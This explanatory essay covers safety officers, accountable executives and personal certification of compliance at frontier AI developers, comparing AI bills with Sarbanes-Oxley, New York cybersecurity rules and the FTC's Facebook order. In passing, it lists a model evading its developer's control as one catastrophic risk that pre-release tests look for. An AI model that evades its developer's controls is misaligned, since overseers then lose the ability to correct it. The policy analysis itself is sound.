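# Safety officers and personal certification of compliance at frontier AI companies

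## What are a designated safety officer and a certifying officer?

A designated safety officer is a named person at a company whose job is to make sure the company follows its safety rules. A certifying officer is a senior executive who signs a statement to a regulator, a board or the public that the company has followed them. Banks, listed companies and the operators of hazardous plants have long had such posts and signed statements. In the past few years, legislators and at least one AI company have proposed them for the few firms that train the most capable AI models, because a mistake in testing such a model could, in the worst case, lead to many deaths.

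Suppose one of these firms plans to release a new model on a Thursday. Its safety framework, which sets out how it tests for and limits the worst dangers, requires three tests before any release. They check whether the model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer networks unaided, and whether it tries to get round its developer's controls. By Tuesday the test teams have filed their reports. The company now needs people to check that the reports cover what the framework requires, decide whether to go ahead with the release on Thursday, and tell people outside the company that it did its tests.

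California already requires something close to that last statement. Under the state's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The company issues the report in its own name, and no individual has to sign it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed rules that go a little further. Before deploying a frontier model, a company would have to confirm separately that it had implemented its framework, and the framework would have to identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer".

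### Overseeing, deciding and signing

In the Thursday case, the designated safety officer is the person who reviews the reports. The officer need not have run any tests, but must know which ones the framework requires, obtain evidence that the teams ran them, and object when something is missing. Suppose the officer finds that the network-intrusion team tested a version of the model from three weeks ago, before a final round of training. The model customers get may be more capable than the one tested.

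The accountable executive decides what happens next. This is a senior line manager, possibly the head of research or the chief executive, who controls money and staff and answers for safety results. The accountable executive can pay for a new test, pull engineers off other work and move the release to the following week. The safety officer can recommend these steps but cannot order them without stop authority, which is the power to halt a training run, internal use or a release without a business executive's consent.

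The certifying officer then signs a statement of the test results in their own name, which a regulator or prosecutor can later compare with the company's records. The officer will seldom have watched a test. In a large company, certifying officers usually rely on sub-certification. The head of the intrusion team signs for the intrusion test, other managers sign for theirs, and the certifying officer relies on those signed statements.

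Actual proposals don't always separate these posts clearly. An early 2025 print of New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), from the New York State Senate, required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", which could describe either an overseer or a decision-maker. The only signature in the print was that of the lead outside auditor. Anthropic's proposed officer would be responsible for both "compliance and implementation", and so would both do the work and check it. A plan from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, separates the roles more clearly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, while an independent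 chief safety officer would report to the board.

Outside auditors can also be confused with certifying officers, because they "certify" things too. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require some developers to hire an auditor to certify that they follow their own published framework. But an auditor has no power over the release date and is responsible for the quality of the audit, not for the tests. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong essay, compares a 2026 federal draft to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on company accounts. In both, managers define the controls and an auditor attests to them. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign for the accounts themselves. A certifying officer for AI safety would be the counterpart of those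 two executives.

One person may hold two or all three of these posts, which is hard to avoid in a small firm. The drawbacks depend on which posts are combined. If the safety officer is also the accountable executive, the person who promised customers a Thursday release also judges whether a three-week-old test is good enough, and even an honest person could get that wrong.

If the safety officer also signs the statement, the signer knows the evidence well but cannot fund a new test. When the executive refuses to delay, the officer must either sign a doubtful statement or refuse and perhaps lose their job. This arrangement makes someone liable for a problem they could not fix. An officer who signed last quarter's statement also has a personal reason to interpret this quarter's bad news favorably.

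Having the same person make the decision and sign the statement is probably the least harmful combination of roles, and it has the advantage that the person who faces punishment also controls the budget. However, the company loses a second senior review of the evidence before the statement goes out, so this arrangement depends heavily on a separate safety officer whose objections can reach the board.

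### Which companies, and which risks

The companies in question are frontier developers, which the California law, in AGORA's text, defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois have adopted the same computing threshold, according to a comparison on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings. All three laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based.

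California calls a safety framework a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the internal governance that makes sure staff carry out the rest. The company decides what to write on each subject and is then legally required to follow it. Anyone who certifies compliance with a framework is therefore certifying that their company followed rules it wrote itself and can change, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

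Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In California it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
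- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats most of this and adds cyber weapons to the list. The 2025 print from the New York State Senate set its threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured. A chatbot that gives one patient fatal medical advice falls outside all of these definitions, so an officer's certification of compliance with a catastrophic risk framework would not cover that case.

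### Company liability and personal liability

When a company breaks such rules, the usual result is entity liability, which means the company pays the penalties or damages and no individual in it does. Illinois is a typical case, where the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

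Entity liability can be much heavier than that and still touch no individual. The 2025 New York print had penalties of up to $10 million and then $30 million. It also directed courts to disregard corporate formalities where a group of companies had arranged its structure to escape liability, but only so as to reach the affiliated companies. Jayapal's plan would let the government shut down a company that broke the terms of its charter, according to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Closure is about as severe as entity liability gets. (The word "person" in these texts is no guide. In the New York print it covers corporations and partnerships as well as human beings.)

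A person with personal liability may face fines, damages, an industry ban or prison. Liability can arise from something the person did, such as signing a false statement, or from the post they held when things went wrong. A certifying officer risks liability mainly because of what they sign, while an accountable executive risks it mainly because of their post. A designated safety officer may have no personal liability. If a framework names someone as responsible for compliance but no statute sets a penalty for that person, the designation does little more than give staff and regulators a contact.

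### How much fault the law requires

A law that punishes individuals also needs a fault standard, meaning what an enforcer must prove about a person's state of mind. There are four main levels of fault. Suppose the release went ahead on Thursday, nobody repeated the intrusion test, and the certifying officer signed a statement that the company had fully tested the released model.

- Strict liability: the officer answers for the false statement even though the test report carried the wrong version number and no sensible check would have exposed it.
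- Negligence: the officer never compared the version in the report with the version for release, as a competent person in the post would have done.
- Recklessness: an engineer had warned that the versions might not match, and the officer saw the risk and signed without asking.
- Knowledge: the officer knew that the team had tested the old version, and signed anyway.

The reasonable steps test, which covers much the same conduct as negligence, clears an officer who did what a competent person in the post would have done to prevent the breach. In the Thursday case, a written procedure for matching version numbers, with spot checks that staff followed it, would largely satisfy the test. The officer needs a file of evidence if they have to prove that the steps were reasonable, but may not need one if the regulator has to prove that they weren't.

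The level of fault required determines who breaks the rule, and existing texts on company statements set it differently. California forbids a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, but exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but careless statement is therefore not exempt, which puts the rule close to negligence. The 2025 New York print forbade only false or misleading statements that the developer made knowingly. A company whose officer never looked at the version numbers would probably have broken the California rule but not the New York one.

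Perjury requires the highest level of fault. Under US federal law, a person commits it only if they wilfully state as true something they do not believe, so a careless signature is not perjury, however bad the consequences. Knowledge is also hard to prove in a large company, because the engineer who knew about the old version is usually not the executive who signed.

### What can happen to the person

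The main sanctions differ in who imposes them, and in whether the company can absorb the blow on the officer's behalf.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Can the company bear it instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A regulator, or a court in a case that a regulator or prosecutor brings | Often, unless the law forbids it |
| Lost pay | The company's board, which withholds or reclaims a bonus; in some fields a regulator or court can order it | Yes, if the board quietly makes it up later |
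| Industry ban | A regulator with power over who may hold a post, or a court | No |
| Civil damages | A court, after a suit by shareholders, victims or a public authority; many suits end in a settlement | Usually |
| Perjury conviction | A criminal court, after a prosecutor brings charges | Legal costs perhaps, but not a prison term |
| Conviction for another crime, such as lying to an agency or defying an order | A criminal court, after a prosecutor brings charges | Legal costs perhaps, but not a prison term |

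The last column reflects indemnification, a company's promise to pay its officers' legal costs, settlements or fines, often backed by insurance. If the promise is broad, the company can end up bearing the cost of a fine imposed on an officer personally.

Some of these sanctions also depend on legal powers or requirements that AI regulation lacks. A ban works in banking because regulators can decide who may hold a senior post, but the three state AI laws set up no body that approves or removes individual officers. A perjury charge needs a statement made under oath or under penalty of perjury, and those laws do not require one from any officer. Other criminal charges need no signature. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an imminent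 catastrophic risk, with civil or criminal penalties for a company that did not comply. According to a PolicyRisk summary of the bill, violating such an order would carry up to $10 million in civil penalties and up to ten years in prison. Since only a person can be imprisoned, an executive who went ahead with a halted release might face prison even without having signed a certificate.

### The position in late 2026

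Named officers and personal signatures are common in finance and safety regulation but rare in AI law, where the California, New York and Illinois statutes direct their penalties at companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed to gain traction while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress on 4 December, all built around a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and emergency powers as the means of enforcing one of them, the SAFE AI Act, and does not mention officers. Officers are prominent in Anthropic's proposed rules, in the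 federal draft, which includes designated senior compliance personnel, and in Jayapal's charter plan, which nobody has yet introduced as a bill.

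## Why hold a person responsible as well as the company?

The state AI laws penalise only companies, and economists have a good reason to start with company liability. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) showed that a company that is strictly liable for all the harm it causes will do what it can to make its employees careful. Its owners will want less harm because the company must pay for it, and they can influence staff through pay, promotion and dismissal. On this view a personal penalty is worth adding only where company liability fails, so most of the argument is about how often that happens.

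### When the harm is larger than the company can pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. His larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant whose failure would cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

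Suppose, for illustration, that an AI developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of releasing a model that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. A safety programme that removed the risk for $3 billion would be worth it for society but not for the shareholders. A larger penalty would not change this, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth.

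Heavier company liability adds deterrence only up to the amount a company can pay. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause catastrophic harm, such as killing 100 people or destroying $1 billion of property. The institute argues that one failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. If so, the damage could also exceed what the developer could absorb, and strict liability would not deter the developer from risking the excess. It would still work well for a $2 billion accident at a company worth $100 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap between liability and damage in nuclear power, where a 1957 US law caps the industry's liability at the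 insurance available, however large the accident.

Compulsory insurance helps only if the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. Shavell supposes that the utility has $200 million of its own and must buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot judge how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them than if its own $200 million were at stake. Insurers would probably have similar trouble judging a developer's safety tests. Shavell's other remedies include direct safety regulation and criminal liability, since the threat of prison may deter someone who is willing to risk their assets.

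The lower the chance of detection, the larger a fine must be to deter a company, and the more likely it is to exceed what the company can pay. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). If a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million by breaking the law and has an 8% chance of getting caught, only a fine above $12.5 million would make the crime unprofitable, and the company can't pay that much. Coffee expected safety violations to be harder to detect than price-fixing, because they can stay inside one firm and because the staff involved can tell themselves that they just made a judgment call. Testing a three-week-old version of a model and deciding that it is close enough fits that description fairly well.

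### When the company cannot punish its own staff enough

Even a company that can pay any fines and damages it owes may fail to make its employees careful, because it can usually do little more to punish them than dismiss them and withhold their pay. Employees who are dismissed can find other jobs.

Polinsky and Shavell give an example of an accident that would cause $500,000 in harm. It has a 4% chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1% chance if the employee is careful. Being careful costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 and cuts the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worth doing. The company threatens to withhold the employee's whole wage, about $32,000, after any accident. But being careful lowers the chance of losing that wage by only three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to the employee, so the employee chooses to be careless.

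Now the state adds a $100,000 fine for the employee. The state can collect money that the company cannot, because people who face jail for non-payment will borrow from relatives if they have to. The employee now stands to lose about $133,000, so reducing the risk of an accident by three percentage points is worth about $4,000 to them, which is enough to make care worthwhile. The company has to raise wages to make up for the risk of the fine, but its total cost per worker still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it pays for fewer accidents.

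The gap grows with the size of the harm. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, with a harm of $1 million, internal discipline produces the right level of care only if the company can take at least $939,000 of the employee's assets. With a harm of $1 billion and their other figures unchanged, the same formula gives about $990 million. A few founders of AI companies may own that much, but the managers who run the tests almost certainly don't. The employee's assets eventually limit fines from the state too, which is why Polinsky and Shavell go on to consider prison.

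### What it takes to deter one person

An executive who thinks only about money, and has no special dislike of risk, will hold back from a violation when:

probability of sanction × personal cost of sanction > personal gain

Suppose shipping a model early adds $10 million to an executive's bonus. The figures below are illustrative, and the cost of prison is the amount this executive would pay to avoid it.

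| Sanction | Cost to the executive | Probability needed to deter | Probability needed if the company reimburses what it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine | $5 million | Not even certainty is enough | Not even certainty is enough |
| Large fine | $40 million | More than 1 in 4 | Not even certainty is enough |
| Industry ban | $60 million in future earnings | More than 1 in 6 | More than 1 in 6 |
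| Prison term | $200 million | More than 1 in 20 | More than 1 in 20 |

A ban deters misconduct only to the extent that misconduct makes the ban more likely. If regulators wrongly ban 5% of careful executives, a careless one must face about a 22% chance of the $60 million ban, rather than 17%, before it deters. Deterrence also depends heavily on what triggers the ban. If shipping early carries a 1% chance of disaster, and the ban follows only a disaster, its expected cost is $600,000, far less than a $10 million bonus. A ban for skipping a required test, or for signing a false statement about it, could be far more likely because it could apply even if no one came to harm. This seems to be one of the better arguments for penalising breaches of procedure as well as bad outcomes.

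### How indemnification and insurance blunt a fine

The last column of the table is close to normal practice. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of the field, Kraakman (1998) argues that well-funded companies invariably protect their managers from ordinary damages through insurance or indemnification. Managers' liability for such harms therefore matters mostly when the company cannot afford to pay the victims.

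This protection was broad in the United States when Mullin and Snyder reviewed it in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (2005). They cite a 2002 survey in which 98% of US firms with more than 500 shareholders insured their directors and officers. State laws excluded wilful crimes from this protection, but insurers could still pay because some federal crimes require little or no proof of intent, and most settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, contained no admission of wrongdoing. The commission had begun to bar defendants in some settlements from claiming the money back.

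Mullin and Snyder found that a legal ban on indemnification usually does more harm than good. Courts sometimes convict honest companies, and employees want higher pay if the company can't cover that risk for them. In their model, a ban burdens honest firms proportionately more than criminal ones. They make an exception for cases where a prosecutor could offer an executive a smaller fine in return for evidence against the company, because that offer is worthless if the company will pay the fine anyway.

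Polinsky and Shavell would also allow a company to indemnify its employee, provided that the company's liability and the employee's together equal the harm. That condition isn't met when a catastrophe causes more harm than the company's assets can cover, so their argument for tolerating indemnification is weakest for the risks that frontier AI laws address.

### Naming someone before anything goes wrong

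A personal penalty also requires identifying who is responsible, which is hard when several people contributed to the failure. In the Thursday case, an engineer changed the model after the intrusion test, a team leader filed the old results, a manager passed them on and an executive signed. Each made a small mistake and could blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 article about government, and later extended it to companies.

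Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects to blaming only the organisation, because that treats careful and careless staff alike. Thompson also objects to blaming only individuals, because that can punish people who could not have prevented the outcome, or let a leader "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. But Thompson thinks investigators are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. "Someone else would have done it" cannot be a valid excuse, because it would excuse everyone involved. Ignorance excuses someone only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee the exact error can still be responsible if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

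Even so, Thompson accepts that the harm from a large organisational failure can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers are too quick to declare a gap between the two. Whoever is right, regulators still face a practical difficulty, because assigning blame after a disaster is slow and political. The 9/11 Commission deliberately blamed no individual, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission.

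Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance, with a specific duty to find and correct faults in how the organisation works. If they neglect that duty, "we will know whom to blame", even when many people contributed to a disaster. Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two conflict, since people often learn the most from colleagues who are also friends.

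Naming a person can change what happens inside a company even if nobody is ever punished, because the named officer has a reason to ask for information. Someone who will have to answer for the intrusion test, for example, is more likely to ask which version the team tested. This effect depends on the fault standard. An officer who can be held liable for carelessness takes a risk by not asking, but if prosecutors must prove knowledge, the officer may be safer not asking. A badly drafted law could therefore lead officers to ask fewer questions than they would if there were no law.

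Personal responsibility also gives the officer a reason to refuse colleagues. It is much easier to tell an impatient chief executive "I could lose my career if I sign this" than "I don't trust your judgment". In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) studied this kind of liability, which falls on people who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Kraakman adds in a later survey that its success depends on how easily a wrongdoer can bypass an honest gatekeeper. An officer's refusal achieves little if the company can quickly appoint someone more compliant.

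### The case for leaving discipline to the company

Companies know far more than regulators about who did what. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, list four ways in which company liability can put that knowledge to use:

- The company punishes wrongdoers itself, often more cheaply and accurately than the state.
- It makes misconduct harder or less rewarding, for example through financial controls or higher pay for managers who obey the law.
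- It monitors staff, investigates them and reports what it finds.
- Its staff believe that it will carry out its threats, because they can see that it would lose money otherwise.

A company can also redesign a process, which sanctioning an individual does not do. If the report included the old version of the model because two databases did not match, banning the executive who signed would not fix the mismatch.

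The state may also waste its effort when it splits a fine between a company and its staff. Under what economists call the equivalence principle, the company can adjust pay to undo any split, so only the total matters. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, shows that the principle fails when an employee may be unable to pay. If a regulator divides a $100 million fine equally between a rich company and an executive with $10 million, it collects only $60 million, and the company has less reason to prevent the accident than if it had owed the whole sum. Pommey concludes that the regulator should put the entire fine on the company, at least when the company has most of the bargaining power over its employee.

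This is consistent with Polinsky and Shavell, who also found that fines on employees add nothing if the state can take only the money that the employer could take. The dispute is over whether the state can take something from employees that the company cannot. It plainly can with a ban or a prison term, but Pommey's model covers only fines.

Overdeterrence is a more serious worry. An officer who approves a release may lose a lot if it goes wrong and gain almost nothing if it goes well. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a safe release is worth $500 million to customers and nothing to the officer. Approving it carries a 1% chance that the officer will be wrongly blamed and receive a ban that costs them $60 million. The expected cost to the officer is $600,000, so a selfish officer will delay the release, however good the evidence that it is safe.

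Polinsky and Shavell propose holding the company strictly liable but punishing the employee only for negligence. An employee who meets the standard of care avoids punishment entirely, which gives a sharper incentive than a penalty after every accident, and the threat of prison can deter carelessness without anyone being imprisoned. They concede that this relies on accurate courts, because if judges often mistake careful people for careless ones, employees will take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities.

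### When each side is right

Company liability is enough when the company can pay for the worst harm it might cause, is fairly likely to get caught, and has someone above the wrongdoer who is willing and able to punish them. A developer that publishes a safety report late probably meets all three conditions, so there is little reason to threaten any individual with a ban.

Heavier penalties on a company don't always help when the main problem is detecting violations. Kraakman's survey describes how a strictly liable company may monitor its staff less, because whatever it finds can be used to convict it. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement make a similar argument about harsh penalties on professional firms.

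Personal liability adds more when the harm could exceed the company's assets, or when the wrongdoer runs the company. Kraakman notes that company liability may do little to deter top managers who commit fraud for their own benefit, especially if the firm is near bankruptcy and they have little left to lose if it fails. A chief executive who believes the company will fail unless it ships this month is in a similar position.

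Holding a person responsible works only if the company cannot reimburse the sanction, the person could have prevented the breach, and courts can recognise reasonable care. The last condition is the most doubtful for frontier AI. A court can easily decide whether a team tested the right version of a model, but it would be much harder to decide whether a competent officer would have thought the tests good enough. Personal liability for that judgment carries the greatest risk of punishing careful people.

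## What does an officer who signs a certification vouch for?

A certificate's wording determines what a court will have to judge later, and the wording of existing US certificates varies considerably.

The best-known officer certifications come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Sections 302 and 906 of the act each require a separate certificate for a listed company's financial reports. Part 500, a rule from New York's financial regulator, has required banks, insurers and other licensed firms to certify their cybersecurity every year since 2018. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, settled a privacy case against Facebook, now Meta. The company paid $5 billion and accepted an order requiring its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its compliance officers to certify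 its privacy programme every quarter.

### From the duty to the filing

The law gives particular people the duty to certify. Section 302, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, places it on a company's principal executive officer and principal financial officer. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires signatures from the "highest-ranking executive" and the chief information security officer. The Facebook order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), names Zuckerberg and the compliance officers. Each pairs the person with the most power over money and staff with a specialist who knows the evidence better. In the Thursday case, the chief executive and the safety officer would both sign.

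In a very small firm, one person may hold both posts, so this pairing does not provide a second signer. *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, guidance from the insurance agents' association Big I New York, tells anyone in that position to sign in both spaces.

The signers then need evidence. Section 302 makes them responsible for internal controls, which are the procedures that bring important information up to them, and requires them to have evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report. The New York State Department of Financial Services' original form, the *Certification of Compliance*, was much vaguer. A senior officer confirmed having reviewed documents "as necessary" and certified compliance to the best of their knowledge. Since the 2023 amendment, a certificate must rest on data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate"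 material compliance. A slide reading "intrusion test: passed" might have met the old wording, but the new wording would call for the test log, with the version number in it.

*Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019), which gives the views of the FTC majority that approved the settlement, says that Facebook staff must sub-certify that the company has implemented each requirement of the privacy programme. The order is unusually explicit that Zuckerberg may rely "solely" on personal knowledge, the sub-certifications, summaries of the quarterly privacy reviews and any material issues in incident reports. This protects a chief executive who never read the underlying documents. The order forbids the company's outside assessor to rely "primarily" on management's assertions, so the assessor has to check things that the chief executive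 can take on trust.

Signers must also disclose the defects they know about. Section 302 requires them to tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves management or other staff with a significant role in those controls. A New York firm that fell materially short cannot certify compliance and must instead file an acknowledgment that lists every section it failed to comply with, describes each failure, and either gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that they are finished. A firm still counts as compliant if its security chief has approved some departures in writing, such as a substitute for multi-factor authentication that is at least roughly as secure.

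Facebook's signers certify that the company "is not aware of any material noncompliance" except what it has corrected or disclosed to the FTC. The certificate can therefore omit a problem that the company has already fixed. This exemption would work badly for AI, because a regulator would want to know if customers had used an inadequately tested model for six weeks before the company repeated the test.

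Finally, the officers sign the certificates and file them on a set schedule. Sarbanes-Oxley certificates accompany each quarterly and annual report, New York's are due by 15 April, and Facebook's go to the FTC within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Zuckerberg signs on the company's behalf and not under oath, although the order does require an oath for some other reports. Simons and colleagues warn that a signer can still face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate, and they cite the federal law against false statements to the government, which requires no oath. So if Congress required AI executives to certify compliance to a federal agency, they could be prosecuted for false certificates even without the perjury clause in Jayapal's plan.

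### Proving that a signature was false

Harvey Pitt, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2002, wanted certification to stop chief executives from pleading ignorance. The two Sarbanes-Oxley certificates treat ignorance differently. Under section 302, the officer's statement is limited to what they know. The officer certifies that, "based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

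The statement required by section 906, which is in Title 18 of the U.S. Code (Crimes and Criminal Procedure), is not limited to what the officer knows. The officer certifies that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's condition. But the criminal penalties apply only to an officer who knew that the report fell short. An officer who makes an honest mistake has therefore signed a false statement without committing a crime under section 906.

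| Certificate | Fault standard | Maximum penalty for the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Not fully settled | None in the section itself, but the SEC can sue |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | Knowledge | $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the officer also acted wilfully |
| New York, Part 500 | No proof of intent for a violation, though intent affects the penalty | The rule states no amount and no separate penalty for signers |
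| Facebook order | Knowing and wilful falsehood, for a criminal charge | A fine and, ordinarily, up to five years in prison |

It is unclear how careless a signer can be without violating section 302. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the SEC's case against the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a water treatment company. The trial judge had held that the two men complied with the SEC's certification rule merely by signing. The appeals court disagreed, ruling that signers need "a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate", as quoted on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings.

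The majority did not decide what state of mind makes a false certificate unlawful. It cited another court's view that rules of this kind require no proof of intent or knowledge, while a concurring judge would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. If the chief executive in the Thursday case signed without asking anyone for evidence about the intrusion test, they would lack a sufficient basis for the signature and might be liable under a rule like section 302's. They would probably not be liable under section 906's standard, because nobody could show that they knew about the old version.

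Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley can also penalize officers who did nothing wrong. When misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the company any bonuses and share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty report, and any profits from selling its shares in that time. The Ninth Circuit held in the Basin Water case that the misconduct need not be their own.

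The act therefore takes money from officers who were merely in charge, but reserves prison for those who knew. An AI law could do the same, but it would need an equivalent of a restatement, a clear event that shows an earlier safety statement was wrong. A company's correction of a published test result might work, but that would give companies a reason not to publish corrections.

### Certifying an outcome, a process or known defects

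FindLaw, a legal information site, condenses the promises in Section 302 into three: the report is accurate, the controls that produced it are effective, and the officers have disclosed the deficiencies. A law could require any one of these alone.

An outcome certificate states that a result is true, as section 906's does for a company's accounts. A process certificate states that the company took certain steps. New York's is mostly a process certificate, since Part 500 requires steps such as yearly penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the firm's systems. A firm that was broken into can still truthfully certify compliance if it had met the requirements. A disclosure certificate states that the signer has revealed the defects they know about. Facebook's certificate combines process and disclosure.

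Here is how each might read for the model due out on Thursday:

- **Outcome:** "This model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks unaided or escape its developer's control."
- **Process:** "Before release we ran the three tests that our safety framework requires, on the version we are releasing, and every result was within the framework's limits."
- **Disclosure:** "The attached list contains every material departure from our framework, and every unresolved safety objection, that I know of after questioning the head of each test team in writing."

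An honest officer could not sign the outcome certificate, because tests can't show that no user will ever get the model to do something dangerous. If someone later used the model to build a weapon, a prosecutor could easily prove the certificate false, but would struggle to prove that the officer had known it was false. A strict liability rule would remove the need to prove knowledge, but it would also punish officers who were careful and unlucky. Adding "to the best of my knowledge" would let honest officers sign, but then the certificate would be false only if the officer privately believed that the model was dangerous.

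Outcome certificates work better for financial accounts than for AI models because accounts mostly describe a period that has ended, and companies prepare them under shared rules. An AI developer has no comparable rules for working out how dangerous its model is, and its officer would be certifying what thousands or millions of users will do with it.

An honest officer could sign the process certificate after checking the logs. It is also the easiest certificate to prove false, because an investigator only has to compare the model version in the intrusion test with the version released. Proving that the officer knew of the mismatch is a separate task. The certificate's main weakness is that an officer can truthfully certify that a dangerous model passed if the framework's intrusion test is too easy.

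An honest officer could sign the disclosure certificate too, and a lie in it would be relatively easy to prove. Suppose the attached list omits the old version, and an investigator finds an email in which an engineer told the officer about it. The email is good evidence both that the certificate was false and that the officer knew. The officer could still argue that they never read the email or thought the problem trivial, but a prosecutor could answer those arguments much more easily than prove what an executive believed about a model's capabilities.

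A disclosure certificate on its own rewards officers who avoid learning about problems. The last few words of the draft guard against this, because records would show whether the officer questioned three people in writing. The best certificate for a frontier model therefore probably combines process and disclosure. No individual would then vouch that the model is safe, but no one can honestly make that promise.

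### Forty signatures beneath one

In a large company, both kinds of statement depend on sub-certifications. Suppose 40 people sub-certify before a release, each is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the officer has about a one in three chance of relying on at least one false statement. If the company certifies every quarter, the chance of a year without a false sub-certification is about 20%. For a 95% chance that all the sub-certifications behind a single certificate are right, each person would have to be right about 99.87% of the time, or wrong about once in 780 signatures.

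Many of those mistakes would not matter, since certificates usually cover only material failures. If five of the 40 statements concern dangerous capabilities, the chance that all five are right is about 95%. The officer would do well to identify those five and check them personally. It also helps to have every statement checked independently. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, the chance that all 40 statements are right rises from 67% to about 92%.

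Errors within one company are probably not independent, however. If all 40 people took the version number from the same database, they would tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that all are right might then be close to 99%, but the 40 signatures would provide hardly more assurance than one. A shared deadline could have a similar effect, because everyone who signs on Wednesday knows the release is on Thursday.

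Chains of signatures can also worsen Thompson's problem of many hands, because everyone in the chain has a signed document to show the court. The team leader can say that the form had no question about versions. Under wording like that of the Facebook order, the chief executive was entitled to rely on the answers.

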